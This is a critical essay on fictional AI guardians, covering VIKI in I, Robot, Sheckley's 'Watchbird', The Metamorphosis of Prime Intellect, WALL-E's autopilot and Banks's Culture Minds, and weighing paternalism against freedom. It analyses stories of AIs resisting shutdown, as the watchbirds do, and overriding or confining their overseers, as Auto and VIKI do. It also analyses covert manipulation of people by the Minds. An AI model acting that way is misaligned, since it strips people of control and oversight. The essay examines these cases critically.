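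Westfahl (2004) suggests in *A.I.: Artificial Incompetence, or, Robots Just Don't Understand* that the screenwriters could have had VIKI cite Asimov's later Zeroth Law. He contrasts her with Asimov's robot Daneel, who followed that law by withdrawing robots from human society "instead of stupidly trying to make himself into a new robot Hitler". This is a little generous to Daneel, who secretly went on steering people.

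Westfahl also compares VIKI with Williamson's humanoids, as another example of overprotective robots oppressing people to preserve them. The comparison fits her motive better than her methods, since she will kill people who get in her way and is apparently unconcerned with small dangers like the darts and sweets that worry the humanoids.

### *Hardwired* and the quarrel over Asimov

Many critics complained that the film had little to do with Asimov. Westfahl called it an "appalling travesty", because Asimov wrote his robot stories to replace the old plot in which robots turn on their makers, and built them around puzzles instead of gunfights. According to the consensus on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, the film bears "only the slightest resemblance" to the stories, though it does make viewers think a little. SF Encyclopedia says the filmmakers understood Asimov's questions about how robots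 might evolve but hardly understood his answers.

The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* defends the film. It accepts that the plot is not Asimov's, but argues that VIKI's reasoning is the kind of puzzle he liked, and compares it to asking whether a robot that must prevent harm should stop people from smoking. That is a good question about the First Law, but it suits the humanoids better than VIKI, because a smoker mainly endangers himself and VIKI is worried about the whole species.

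The resemblance is slight because the film began as a separate script, *Hardwired*, which Jeff Vintar sold to Disney in 1995. In it, a detective investigates a death in a sealed room, and all the suspects are machines. In Screenwriters Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004), Vintar recalls that Disney moved the story to a space station and eventually turned it into a monster film with marines. Fox took over the original script and later acquired the rights to Asimov's collection. Vintar then renamed his heroine Susan Calvin, added the Three Laws and changed the name of the company. "That is really it," he says, apart from a scene based on "Little Lost Robot" in which the suspect hides among identical robots.

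In Vintar's draft of August 2002, the villain is Hector, a computer with a smiling yellow face, rather than VIKI, and there is no curfew. Hector kills one scientist for inventing a living robot. He predicts that people and machines will merge in about four hundred years, and he wants to save humanity as it now exists. He gets around the First Law by dividing the killing among several robots, each of which performs one harmless step, such as holding the victim's head or opening his mouth.

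The studio later had VIKI replace Hector, a change Vintar told Bullard and Weiss "still breaks my heart". The takeover probably entered the script at about the same time. Vintar says Akiva Goldsman, who rewrote the script after Will Smith signed on to play Spooner, turned a murder mystery into a story about saving the world. The number of robots in the hiding scene rose from 50 to 1,000.

Hector's case is much weaker than VIKI's, since he kills a man to prevent something that may be centuries away and may not be bad. But the draft treats his question more seriously than the film treats hers. When Hector asks for help in protecting the future, Spooner answers that the human race is not his responsibility and that Hector is a murderer. Hector then asks who is responsible for the future, and Spooner thinks about it and says he doesn't know.

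## Three variations: "Watchbird", Prime Intellect and the autopilot in WALL-E

VIKI stretches the First Law in one step, from protecting people to protecting humanity. In Robert Sheckley's short story "Watchbird" (*Galaxy*, February 1953), machines stretch a rule gradually as they learn from experience.

### "Watchbird"

In "Watchbird", the rule is to stop murder. Scientists have found that most people who are about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. A watchbird, a small flying machine, can detect these from the air and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. But some killers show no such signs, and a watchbird that relied on these signs would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. So the makers add learning circuits. Each watchbird works out new ways to recognise murder and sends them to all the others, and no person monitors the machines.

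Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, dislikes the learning circuits but can't quite say why. His chief engineer, Macintyre, reassures him by listing what is built into the watchbirds. Their purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder, defined as an act of violence "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of one living organism by another. Most murderers show the chemical and electrical signs, and the watchbirds can find the rest by applying the definition. Macintyre thinks this is foolproof.

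At first he seems to be right. A watchbird stuns a panicking thief who is about to shoot a grocer. Another stops a hired killer who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signs. It knocks him down twice, and when he keeps trying to aim, it kills him. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again, and people can walk in the parks after dark. Mill would have little to object to so far, because the watchbirds use force only to protect other people.

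Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen tells the meat packers to mechanise and tries not to worry. Another flies into a prison and stops an execution, knocking down the warden and two guards. Watchbirds stop a farmer from whipping his horse, a hunter from shooting a deer, and a fisherman from catching fish for his starving family. One gives an old man a mild shock to stop him from swatting a fly, and the shock stops his heart. Later, when a surgeon makes an incision, a watchbird drives him from the table and stands guard while his patient dies.

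The cases the watchbirds discover all fall strictly within the definition that Macintyre recited. A pig, a condemned man and a trout are all living organisms, and a scalpel does break the skin. The definition was written with the cases that everybody calls murder in mind, and it left out the exceptions.

The definition itself starts to grow when Washington orders a shutdown. The watchbirds have no central control, so workers must switch them off one by one when they come in for their weekly repairs. One plant disposes of about a quarter of its birds before the rest conclude that watchbirds are living organisms, because they move, sense and respond, and that whoever switches one off is a murderer. They then stop coming in. Gelsen protests that they have no sense of self-preservation. That was true when they left the factory, but they have since acquired one from the definition, without any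 fear of death.

The watchbirds reason that if they are alive, other machines may be too. When a tired driver pulls over for a nap and reaches for the ignition key, a watchbird knocks him back in his seat, because it regards the car as a living organism that turning the key would stop. Switching off a radio also counts as killing. The watchbirds soon extend their protection to crops, bacteria and the Earth itself, so farmers may not plough. They electrocute rabbits for eating vegetables and kill a butterfly for harming a rose.

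They also become deadlier. Their original instructions let them kill a murderer if everything else fails, and by their own count murder has soared since they began work. Most of the rise comes from counting things like parked cars and swatted flies as murders, but the watchbirds conclude that mild shocks do not work and start giving lethal ones. Murder in the ordinary sense also rises by half, because they are too busy guarding cars and attacking spiders to stop it.

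The watchbirds forbid one kind of act and take no account of the harm that follows from forbidding it. They do not respond to famine, because a person can starve without anyone committing an act of violence. The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law would have required them to consider the surgeon's patient and the hungry fisherman.

Macintyre decides that the makers should have told the watchbirds that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen answers that this would require knowing exactly what murder is and why it happens, and that people who knew that would not need watchbirds. The second claim is unconvincing, because a precise definition would not stop anyone from being shot in an alley, and people might still want a machine that could. But Gelsen is right that listing exceptions is hard, since a list that covered butchers, surgeons and hangmen would probably have left out ignition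 keys.

The government responds by building the Hawks, machines whose sole function is to kill watchbirds. They are faster and better armoured than the watchbirds, and they learn more quickly. They have no restricting circuits, because the engineers are in a hurry and remote control would be too slow. Gelsen wants to let the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year. That is also a bad plan, because the harvest is already failing and he has no answer for the people who would starve in the meantime. The Hawks bring down 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next, as the survivors learn to take cover. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and suggests designing something to hunt the Hawks. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that some living organisms are not made of metal.

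### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

Watchbirds break down without repairs, but the computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and put online in 2002, can rebuild itself and everything else. Its designer, Lawrence, has given it the Three Laws. They first matter after a man with a rifle opens fire in a television studio where Lawrence is showing off the machine. Prime Intellect then refuses to appear on stage with Lawrence, even when he threatens to order it to. Lawrence is annoyed, but he is too proud of the machine to remove the link it has made between live television and snipers.

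Prime Intellect's chips communicate through the "Correlation Effect", a fictional loophole in quantum mechanics. When Prime Intellect works out that the same effect can move matter, Lawrence hurriedly tries to add rules to the First Law. Prime Intellect accepts rules against altering people without their permission and against reading their minds to predict their behaviour. It rejects a rule against using technology to manipulate anyone's surroundings without permission, because this conflicts with something it is already doing.

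Prime Intellect saves the life of Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer, after a nurse in a hospital two kilometres away gives her too much morphine. It squeezes her heart until it beats, removes the drug molecule by molecule, and then takes out the tumours. It needs more processing power to understand what else is wrong with her, so it builds more of itself. It then learns from a medical encyclopaedia that Caroline is simply old, and that everyone on the planet will die in much the same way unless something prevents it. Within hours it has also made every nuclear weapon harmless. It is hard to point to a moment when a decent machine would have left her to die. Lawrence could still have tried the circuit breakers in the basement, but he could not bring himself to kill what he had made.

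Nearly six hundred years later, nobody dies permanently. People live in Cyberspace, where Prime Intellect gives them almost anything they ask for. Some have become animals, and others have given up bodies altogether. Caroline is young again and has become a Death Jockey. Death Jockeys seek out painful and lethal experiences under contracts that stop Prime Intellect from rescuing them if they change their minds, though it resurrects them afterwards.

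Caroline hates this world. She tells Prime Intellect that to be human "you have to have something to fight, to resist, to work for", and that now there is nothing left to do but pass the time. Her complaint is different from those of the family in Two Rivers. Aurora, shut out of her kitchen by the humanoids, would be better off if they unlocked the door. Caroline is free to use any kitchen, or even set fire to it, but Prime Intellect will put right whatever she does there, so it makes no difference whether she does it well or badly. Gay, who gave up the violin because the humanoids would always play better, is closer to her position.

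Williams uses blackjack to explain the problem in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, his essay about the novel. He had met card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars an hour changed hands. Winning the first million was an adventure, but winning the second was a grind. He thinks that people enjoy even a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them, and that a person with unlimited power eventually runs out of changes worth making.

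The novel contains some good evidence against Caroline's view. To reach Lawrence, who lives alone on an artificial planet, visitors must pass a survival test he designed. Caroline spends 86 days on a derelict spaceship, most of them building an outrigger canoe, and then another 186 days rowing and sailing it about six thousand kilometres across an ocean. She could easily have failed, and by the end she is so absorbed that she takes a moment to recognise her own name. She has evidently found something to work for without any risk of permanent death. She might reply that the voyage mattered only because she hoped to change the real world by completing it. But most of the eight people who reached Lawrence before her were enthusiasts who congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and went home.

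Caroline's complaint also depends partly on a prohibition. Prime Intellect forbids very little, but it does forbid permanent death, the possibility of which would give her life stakes again. If it let her choose to be mortal, she could have those stakes without taking anything from her neighbours. People in Banks's Culture can decline to keep a backup of their minds and so risk dying permanently. Under the First Law, Prime Intellect cannot let Caroline take that risk.

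### How Caroline crashes the machine

Lawrence can no longer change Prime Intellect, but he can watch its reasoning on an old television set. For any action, the screen shows a number called the Action Potential:

Action Potential = harm from acting ÷ harm from not acting

Prime Intellect has to act when the number falls below 1. The number for reversing the Change, the event that put everyone in Cyberspace, is 4.6. It was once 37, but fell to about 12 when Caroline drove her former nurse, AnneMarie, insane. AnneMarie now only stimulates the pleasure centres of her own brain. Prime Intellect has no fixed test for who counts as human, and is not certain that she still does.

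Caroline tries to increase that doubt. She says she has not considered herself human since the Change, and the number drops to 3.8. She says it is probably too late for people like AnneMarie (3.2), and that Prime Intellect will have to help others do the same to themselves, because they will order it to (2.8). She argues that, given eternity, everybody will fall into this trap (1.4), so the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented (1.12). Lawrence says he agrees, and the number falls to 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his own pleasure centre, and the screen shows 0.999.

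The argument depends on the claim that everyone will eventually succumb. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succumbing each year. If that chance never changes, half of humanity will have succumbed after about 6,900 years, and eventually everyone will. But the most tempted people would presumably succumb first, so the yearly chance would fall among those who remained. If it halved every century, only about 2 per cent of people would ever succumb. Prime Intellect could also try something milder, such as a time limit on the stimulation. It already insists on time limits for Death Jockey contracts because of what happened to AnneMarie.

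Caroline goes ahead even though Lawrence has warned her that there are not enough resources to undo the Change and that trying would most likely lock everything up forever. By then there are more human beings than there were inhabitants on four hundred alien worlds, and Lawrence has told her that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. She and Lawrence consult none of them. Bakst, who broke Asimov's Multivac, was similarly high-handed, but he left five million people alive who could object. Caroline risks a vast number of lives to end a boredom that many of those people do not share.

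Caroline has a better reason than boredom. At the time of the Change, Prime Intellect shut down the four hundred worlds where it had found alien life, because their inhabitants might one day learn to do the same to humanity. The risk was very small, but the possible harm to people was very great, and the harm to the aliens counted for nothing because Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude them. Caroline crossed the ocean to accuse Lawrence of murdering the aliens, and she hopes that a broken Prime Intellect might start their worlds up again. That would be a strong argument for her side if it were likely, but Lawrence tells her he is not sure Prime Intellect could do it.

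After the crash, the two of them are in an empty world and apparently mortal. They discover that another day is worth working for because they cannot be sure of having it. Williams has since suggested that they may wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten next chapter, and he says in *So what happend to the Transmigration?* that his planned sequel will assume everybody does. This would bring back the dead, but Caroline had no reason to expect it, so it would not excuse her.

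It would also make Prime Intellect more like the humanoids. On this reading, the empty world is an experiment in keeping people happy over the long term, and Prime Intellect has learned that it "cannot rely entirely on what people think they need". After six centuries of mostly giving people what they asked for, it would be giving Caroline hardship for her own good and letting her think it was real. Williams adds that she would be furious when she found out, and one solution might be to make her forget.

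### The autopilot in *WALL-E*

In Andrew Stanton's animated film *WALL-E* (2008), a ship's captain makes the complaint about an empty, comfortable life. In 2105 the corporation Buy n Large evacuated people from an Earth covered in rubbish, on what it advertised as a five-year cruise while robots cleaned up. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still aboard the starliner *Axiom*. They ride in hovering chairs, drink their meals and talk through screens a few inches from their faces. They can barely stand, but hardly anyone minds. One woman discovers that the ship has a swimming pool only after the robot WALL-E accidentally disconnects her screen. Essays on AI often use these passengers as an image of comfortable decline.

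The autopilot, Auto, is a ship's wheel with a red electronic eye. In 2110 the head of Buy n Large decided that the clean-up had failed because the planet was too toxic, and he secretly ordered the autopilots to take control and never return to Earth. The order was sensible given what he knew. But the ship kept sending out probes to look for plants, and under its published procedure the discovery of a living plant starts the journey home. The two instructions did not conflict for almost seven centuries, because the probes never found anything. When a probe finally brings back a seedling, Auto has it stolen.

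Captain McCrea makes Auto play the old message and says that the plant proves it wrong. Auto replies that this is irrelevant, and as far as the order goes, Auto is correct. The man who gave it told the autopilots not to go back. His reason was that the air was poisonous, but he did not make the order depend on that, so no discovery about the air could cancel it. He is long dead, and because the message was secret, generations of captains never knew that there was anything to question. The watchbirds went wrong by drawing conclusions from everything they saw, but Auto would have done much better if it had been a little more willing to do the same.

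Auto tells McCrea that on the *Axiom* they will survive. "I don't want to survive," he shouts. "I want to live!" He has just complained that he has spent his whole life sitting and doing nothing, like everyone else on board. Earlier he insisted on making the morning announcements himself because it was the one thing he got to do. He wants something fairly close to what Caroline wants, but he has found a particular job, looking after a damaged planet. His grievance is also simpler than hers, because Auto forbids him to go there and locks him in his quarters when he persists.

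Unlike Colossus or the humanoids, Auto has an off switch. McCrea has to stand up from his chair to reach it, while the ship tilts and the passengers slide across the deck. After switching Auto off, he takes the passengers back to Earth without asking whether they want to go.

Auto had a better case than the film gives it. One seedling is weak evidence that a planet can feed a shipload of people who have never walked far or grown anything, and McCrea has seen recordings of how bad Earth still looks. He could have kept the *Axiom* in orbit and sent down more probes, or some volunteers. But his decision to land is far easier to reverse than Caroline's. The ship lands intact, so the passengers can presumably sleep aboard it if the first crop fails. The closing credits show them learning to farm, fish and build, with the robots working beside them.

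## The Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture

The Culture is a galactic society in ten books that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Superintelligent AIs called Minds control its ships and habitats. Nobody in the Culture could switch them off the way Captain McCrea switches off the autopilot in *WALL-E*, and hardly anybody wants to. The Minds could easily keep everyone away from knives and open windows, as Williamson's humanoids do, but they let people go rafting on lava. Banks's readers include some heads of AI companies, such as Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Several of his characters, however, think that the people of the Culture have lost something important.

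### Abundance, votes and secession

In his online essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes a civilisation of about thirty trillion people. It began some nine thousand years before the stories, when people from seven or eight humanoid species, living on ships and space habitats, formed an alliance to stay independent of the states and companies they came from. Banks thought rebellion would be easier in space because an army can besiege a town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave, and a government that destroys it loses a valuable asset. The people aboard also depend on one another to survive, so he expected these societies to have "socialism within, anarchy without".

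The Culture doesn't use money because it has no shortages. Most people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and can each hold perhaps 50 billion people. Machines too simple to be conscious do the work. Anyone who wants a job can supervise some of it, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to the number of people who want to do it.

The Culture also relies on manners instead of laws. People stop inviting an offender to parties and post sarcastic anonymous articles about him on the network. This may be harsher than it sounds. Mill, whose case against paternalism the Culture mostly follows, thought public disapproval could oppress people more thoroughly than the law. But a Culture citizen who cannot bear his neighbours can freely move to another habitat.

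Anyone may call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone the result affects, human or machine, has one vote. The Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision. People serve as liaison officers, mostly by rota, because the Culture tries to give people power in inverse proportion to how much they want it. Votes count for less on ships, though Banks says even the most arrogant ship will "at least pretend to listen" when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

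It is hard to tell how much these votes matter. A Mind clever enough to run an Orbital could probably talk its inhabitants into most things. The best evidence that they do matter comes from the Culture's war with the Idirans, a species of religious conquerors. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Much of this Peace faction never rejoined, and it still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. The majority let the faction leave at the start of a dangerous war, when it could have used every ship.

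These were whole communities, though, and presumably their own Minds went with them. A person who leaves alone may join another civilisation, but he loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the section that deals with other societies, supervises his arrival so that he does not start with too great an advantage over the locals. Banks was thinking mainly of megalomaniacs who want to be worshipped on some backward planet, and the restrictions are sensible for them. They also make leaving harder for someone who merely dislikes being looked after, though the terms are still more generous than those Kuno faced in Forster's underground city, which he climbed out of without permission.

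### Lava, backups and the choice to die

In *Look to Windward* (2000), people go lava rafting on an Orbital called Masaq'. The Culture can record a person's mind and load it into a new body, so most of the rafters would come back if the lava killed them. Some have chosen to keep no recording and would die permanently, but the Hub Mind that runs the Orbital still lets them go.

Backups reduce what people lose by dying. Suppose each lava-rafting trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and a man goes once a year for 350 years. He has about a 30 per cent chance of dying on the lava. If he dies, he loses only a few days of memories if he has a recent backup, but the rest of a very long life if he has none. Forbidding the sport would therefore do little good for most rafters, who have backups. It would do a lot of good for those without backups, if staying alive were all that mattered to them,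 so they are the better test of whether the Minds respect people's choices.

Some philosophers would say the man in the new body is only a copy and the rafter is dead. If they are right, backups do not make the sport safer, and the Minds allow much more death than they seem to. The decision to raft would still be the rafter's, and he presumably knows the argument.

Banks's characters take more ordinary risks too. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, Fal 'Ngeestra falls while climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day. Most people in the Culture can switch pain off, but Banks told Strange Horizons that not everybody does, and that doing so is a bit like ignoring a warning light in a car. The novel's narrator says that machines leave people free for "the things that really mattered in life", including climbing high mountains without a safety harness (quoted in SuperSummary's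 *Consider Phlebas*).

People in the Culture normally live for three and a half to four centuries and then die, since they think it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural, but some choose biological immortality and others go into Storage, to be woken at a set date or when something interesting happens. Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent in *Consider Phlebas*, goes into Storage after the Idiran war and asks to sleep until the Culture can show statistically that fighting saved more lives than it took. The Culture wakes her centuries later, and after a few months she kills herself. Nobody prevents it, as Jack Williamson's humanoids would have.

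A person can refuse to have her mind backed up only if she knows about it. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a rich man murders Lededje Y'breq, whom he owns as a slave in a society outside the Culture. She wakes up on a Culture ship because, years earlier, a different ship had visited and put a recording device in her brain without explaining what it was. She is glad to have the chance for revenge, but the visiting ship could not have known that she would want another life.

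### What the Minds restrict

The Culture defines murder as irretrievable brain death or the total loss of an AI's personality. It offers the killer treatment and assigns him a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. In *The Player of Games* (1988), when a foreign official asks whether that is all, his Culture guest replies that the killer also doesn't get invited to many parties.

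*Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) compares the slap-drone to an electronic ankle bracelet and argues that slap-drones would end reoffending and take away one of the state's main jobs. A slap-drone stops a killer from killing again but otherwise lets him do as he pleases. Unlike Sheckley's watchbirds, it can tell a surgeon from a murderer, because drones in the Culture are about as intelligent as people.

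Lededje's case is less comfortable. The ship that revives her suspects that she means to go home and kill her owner, so it gives her a slap-drone before she has hurt anybody. Her owner is a rapist and murderer, and no court in his society will try him. A second ship, a warship that enjoys violence, disagrees with the first Mind and helps her escape the drone.

The Minds also restrict themselves. They can read people's thoughts, but a very strong taboo forbids it. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks the taboo to investigate genocides. It enters the mind of an old man who once helped run one, makes him dream that he is among his victims, and leaves him dead in his bed. Other ships call it *Meatfucker* and avoid it. It receives no other punishment, and Special Circumstances, Contact's department for espionage and dirty tricks, still gives it work.

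The taboo against reading minds must allow some deaths, since a Hub that read everyone's mind could stop a murder while the murderer was still planning it. Banks's essay treats murder as something that still happens, so the Minds evidently accept a few deaths to keep people's thoughts private. A custodian that gave absolute priority to preventing harm could not accept those deaths.

The Minds monitor everyone but stop when someone asks them to, according to the critic Alan Jacobs's essay *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis. Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible", though liberals have usually wanted stronger protection from surveillance than a promise to stop when asked.

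### Horza and the word "pets"

Banks introduced the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, whose hero, Bora Horza Gobuchul, hates it. Horza is a Changer, a human who can take on other people's appearance, and he spies for the Idirans. He thinks their religion is nonsense and knows how many people they kill, but he sides with them because they rely on themselves. In a speech quoted in Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018), he tells Balveda, "You're ruled by your machines. You're an evolutionary dead end."

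Horza also believes that the Minds started the war because they want a tidy galaxy without waste, and he predicts that they will one day notice how wasteful the Culture's own humans are. In the later novels, some set many centuries after his death, the Minds still have not turned on anyone for being inefficient. This counts against his prediction, but it is limited reassurance, since nobody could stop them if they did.

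Fal, trying to understand Horza from a distance, reflects that somebody designed the Changers for war, so they did not evolve in any way he would call natural. She suspects that his hatred is really for himself. She may be right, but his motives don't determine whether his complaint that machines rule the Culture is true.

Critics often complain that the humans are pets, a word Banks used himself. In his essay he wrote that humans are unnecessary for running starships and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He said the same of the smaller drones, so he was describing anyone who is not the Mind. *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011) repeats the phrase about humans and Minds in general, and Banks adds there that in a way the humans give the Minds a reason to live. He also thought a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a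 flea bossing a human about.

Readers still argue about the word. In the comments at Reactor, one commenter calls it nonsense because the Minds consistently respect people's autonomy. Another is tired of critics who think they have discovered an objection that Banks had already given to his first hero.

People in the Culture have far more control over their lives than pets do. A dog's owner decides what it eats, whether it breeds and when to put it down, while people in the Culture make these decisions for themselves and can also vote and move out. But they resemble pets in that the Minds do not need their help and could end their freedom whenever they wished. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. On that view, everyone in the Culture is unfree, however well they live.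 On the more common view, that a person is free when nobody actually interferes with him, they are probably the freest people in fiction.

### How the Minds use Gurgeh

*The Player of Games* shows the Minds interfering. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. Special Circumstances wants him to spend years travelling to and from the Empire of Azad, where a vast and complicated game decides who holds office, including the emperor.

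A spiteful drone named Mawhrin-Skel, apparently a Special Circumstances reject, helps Gurgeh cheat in a match he is already winning so that he can score a perfect victory. It then reveals that it has recorded everything and threatens to disgrace him unless he gets it reinstated. Gurgeh accepts the mission so that he can ask for the drone's reinstatement in return. He plays his way up to the emperor, and the empire collapses. On the last page the reader learns, though Gurgeh never does, that Mawhrin-Skel was working for Special Circumstances all along and went with him in disguise.

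Azad is a slave-owning state whose rulers watch torture for entertainment. Special Circumstances could fairly say that ending it justified a few bad weeks for Gurgeh, one bored man. A Mind could hardly have taken his place, because the Azadians would not have let a machine compete. But Special Circumstances could have told him the truth and asked him to go, and if he had refused, it could have asked someone else, though perhaps nobody else was good enough. Asimov's Machines used the same kind of hidden steering to remove their opponents. Gurgeh had done nothing to oppose the Minds, so even harmless, law-abiding people can be steered this way.

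The Culture is supposed to make its largest decisions by referendum, but in *Excession* a handful of Minds very nearly make one without a vote. They secretly arrange a war to put an end to the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty, because they know the Culture would never vote to attack first. Other Minds uncover the plot, and one of the conspirators destroys itself in remorse. People play little part in the story, and Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the main plot is "played out over their heads".

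The Minds' tolerance is mostly for their own citizens, and outsiders get even less say. Contact interferes in less advanced societies, openly or in secret, whenever it predicts from its statistics that this will do more good than harm. In *Look to Windward*, it tries to weaken a caste system among the Chelgrians, who never agreed to be part of its calculations, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture was wrong in this case, but that it admits the mistake and uses the lesson in its future calculations.

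### "Amputation of Destiny"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has a complaint that would hold even if the Minds never manipulated anybody. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he argues that the Minds have taken over the role of main character in the Culture, as the lion Aslan does in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children are the heroes of *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but Aslan defeats the witch and could have managed without them.

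Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby. Anyone who would prefer that must admit that the Minds' presence is a drawback, even if the benefits outweigh it. Banks wrote in *Consider Phlebas* that Contact's good works were the "sole justification" for the Culture's easy life, but Yudkowsky answers that the Minds could do this work better and faster, so it cannot justify the humans' existence. He adds that helping victims cannot give life a lasting meaning, because a successful society will run out of victims to help. In his view, if the life people lead is not worth having for its own sake, it needs to change.

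He proposes keeping superintelligences out of the areas where people compete, or else creating people with different emotions who would not mind their presence. He would like existing people to grow more intelligent gradually and eventually become Minds themselves. Until then, he would rather have a powerful machine with no inner life, which could help people without becoming a character in their story.

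One reader replied that out of six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow the rest just as a machine would. This is a real problem for the remedy, because preventing it would require something powerful enough to hold the ambitious back. Another reader argued that human societies need the Minds to protect them from people who seek power and glory. Yudkowsky had anticipated that kind of reply and said it makes the Minds a necessary evil. The second reader also pointed to humans whose judgment the Minds respect. Fal is one, but there are only a few dozen among trillions of people.

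Banks gave his own answer in *Look to Windward*, eight years before Yudkowsky wrote. The composer Ziller asks the Hub whether it could write a symphony as good as his, and it says it could. When he asks what the point of composing is, the Hub tells him about people who spend days struggling up a mountain and find others picnicking at the top who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to climb, and the others' easier trip doesn't take that experience away from them.

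Banks told Kirkus Reviews in an interview that there is no point in competing with machines that will eventually do everything better, and that people should be good at being human. He told another interviewer, Conyers, that machines can do everything better than people except be human and, arguably, have fun.

The mountain is a good answer to the worry about achievement. Chess computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but people still enjoy chess and admire its champions. The mountain is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who wants people to do things with lasting consequences, because a climb changes little in the world. Banks partly agreed with him. In his essay, he says the Culture's people would feel slightly empty if they only enjoyed themselves, so they need Contact's work to feel "vicariously useful". Contact is a small organisation, and most citizens rarely meet one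 of its ships, so their sense of usefulness comes from work that others do.

But very few people today are main characters in Yudkowsky's sense either. A nurse or a bus driver does not decide what happens to the species, and her life matters mainly to the people around her. Citizens of the Culture still matter to each other in this way. They bring up children in large households full of aunts and cousins, and a friend's death is still as great a loss. But the nurse also knows that somebody would suffer if she stayed at home, and Culture citizens have no work like that. For people who get most of their self-respect from such work, Yudkowsky is describing a real loss, and climbing would not make up for it.

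### Heath and Rumpala on a society run by machines

Heath, a philosopher, accepts much of this. He calls the Culture a "benevolent technocracy" of AIs and thinks Horza is really looking for a deeper meaning, which the Culture conspicuously fails to provide. Work gives most people their sense of achievement, and he argues that a hobby cannot replace work because nothing would change if a person dropped the hobby.

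Heath's argument is a little too broad, because friendships and marriages are also optional, and they matter a great deal to the people in them. It works best for solitary pastimes, which may be why Banks's unhappiest citizens tend to be people like Gurgeh, who is brilliant at something nobody else needs.

Heath is more interested in why such a society would win. He says cultures used to spread largely because they helped people grow food, fight wars or run a state. Once machines do all that, cultures compete only on how well they attract converts. The Culture offers pleasure and free choice, which appeal to almost everyone. It then relieves the emptiness that follows by giving its people a mission to bring the same freedom to others, which is also how it spreads. Heath therefore compares it with the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet, and says that Banks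 tricks readers into taking the Borg's side.

Heath goes too far when he concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. Banks writes in his essay that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture, and that the Culture does not encourage immigration because it looks too much like colonialism. The Culture has also known about Earth since 1977 and left it alone as part of a control group, to measure whether interference does any good. But the novels give Heath some support. He quotes a politician in *Use of Weapons* who suspects the Culture thinks its machines should run every civilisation, and who observes, "Fewer people want that."

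Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, takes the Culture seriously as a form of anarchism. Intelligent machines handle most of the community's affairs, which frees people for other things. He finds many correspondences with anarchist thought, but concludes that the novels raise problems that the various schools of anarchism have not yet dealt with. One such problem is whether the Culture has abolished government. Anarchists have traditionally wanted to get rid of rulers, and the Culture has no president, police force or tax collector, but a Hub controls the air. The answer depends on whether machines that run everything but rarely give orders count as rulers.

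### Why the Minds are not humanoids

Abundance does not explain why the Minds permit risk and Jack Williamson's humanoids forbid it, because the humanoids provide abundance too. It does make tolerating risk easier, since a Mind loses little by letting a man whose mind is backed up fall into a volcano, but the Minds also let people without backups take such risks.

The right to leave explains somewhat more. Underhill would have been all right if he could have moved to a town without humanoids, but the humanoids would never allow it, because people who leave might get hurt. A right to leave therefore depends on the machines' willingness to honour it. The founders of the Culture may have been able to enforce theirs by flying away. By the time of the novels, Contact can follow a private starship anywhere, so a citizen who leaves relies on the Minds' good will just as one who stays does.

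The number of Minds probably helps as well. Minds argue, gossip and shun one another, whereas the humanoids' central brain has no equal to tell it that it is wrong. This protects people from a single bad Mind, but would not if nearly all the Minds changed their views together.

The Minds also treat unhappiness differently from the humanoids, who drugged Ruth Forester for complaining of boredom. Most people in the Culture can release mood-altering drugs from their own glands whenever they like. Banks says that if everybody chose to spend most of their time drugged, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality and, he hopes, try to improve it. The Culture treats discontent as information about the society, which gives the Minds a way to discover their mistakes.

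These differences mostly come from the Minds' values, and Banks does not really explain where those values come from. AIs design new AIs to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thoughts, but none of these traits is kindness. Banks argues that a uniform universe would bore an intelligent machine, which gives Minds a reason to keep people around and let them differ. But Colossus was also curious about people, and its curiosity led to the Emotional Study Center on Tahiti. A commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, says that the Culture is egalitarian because the Minds want it to be, and that Banks avoided the question of why they should want it "simply by presuming that it is so".

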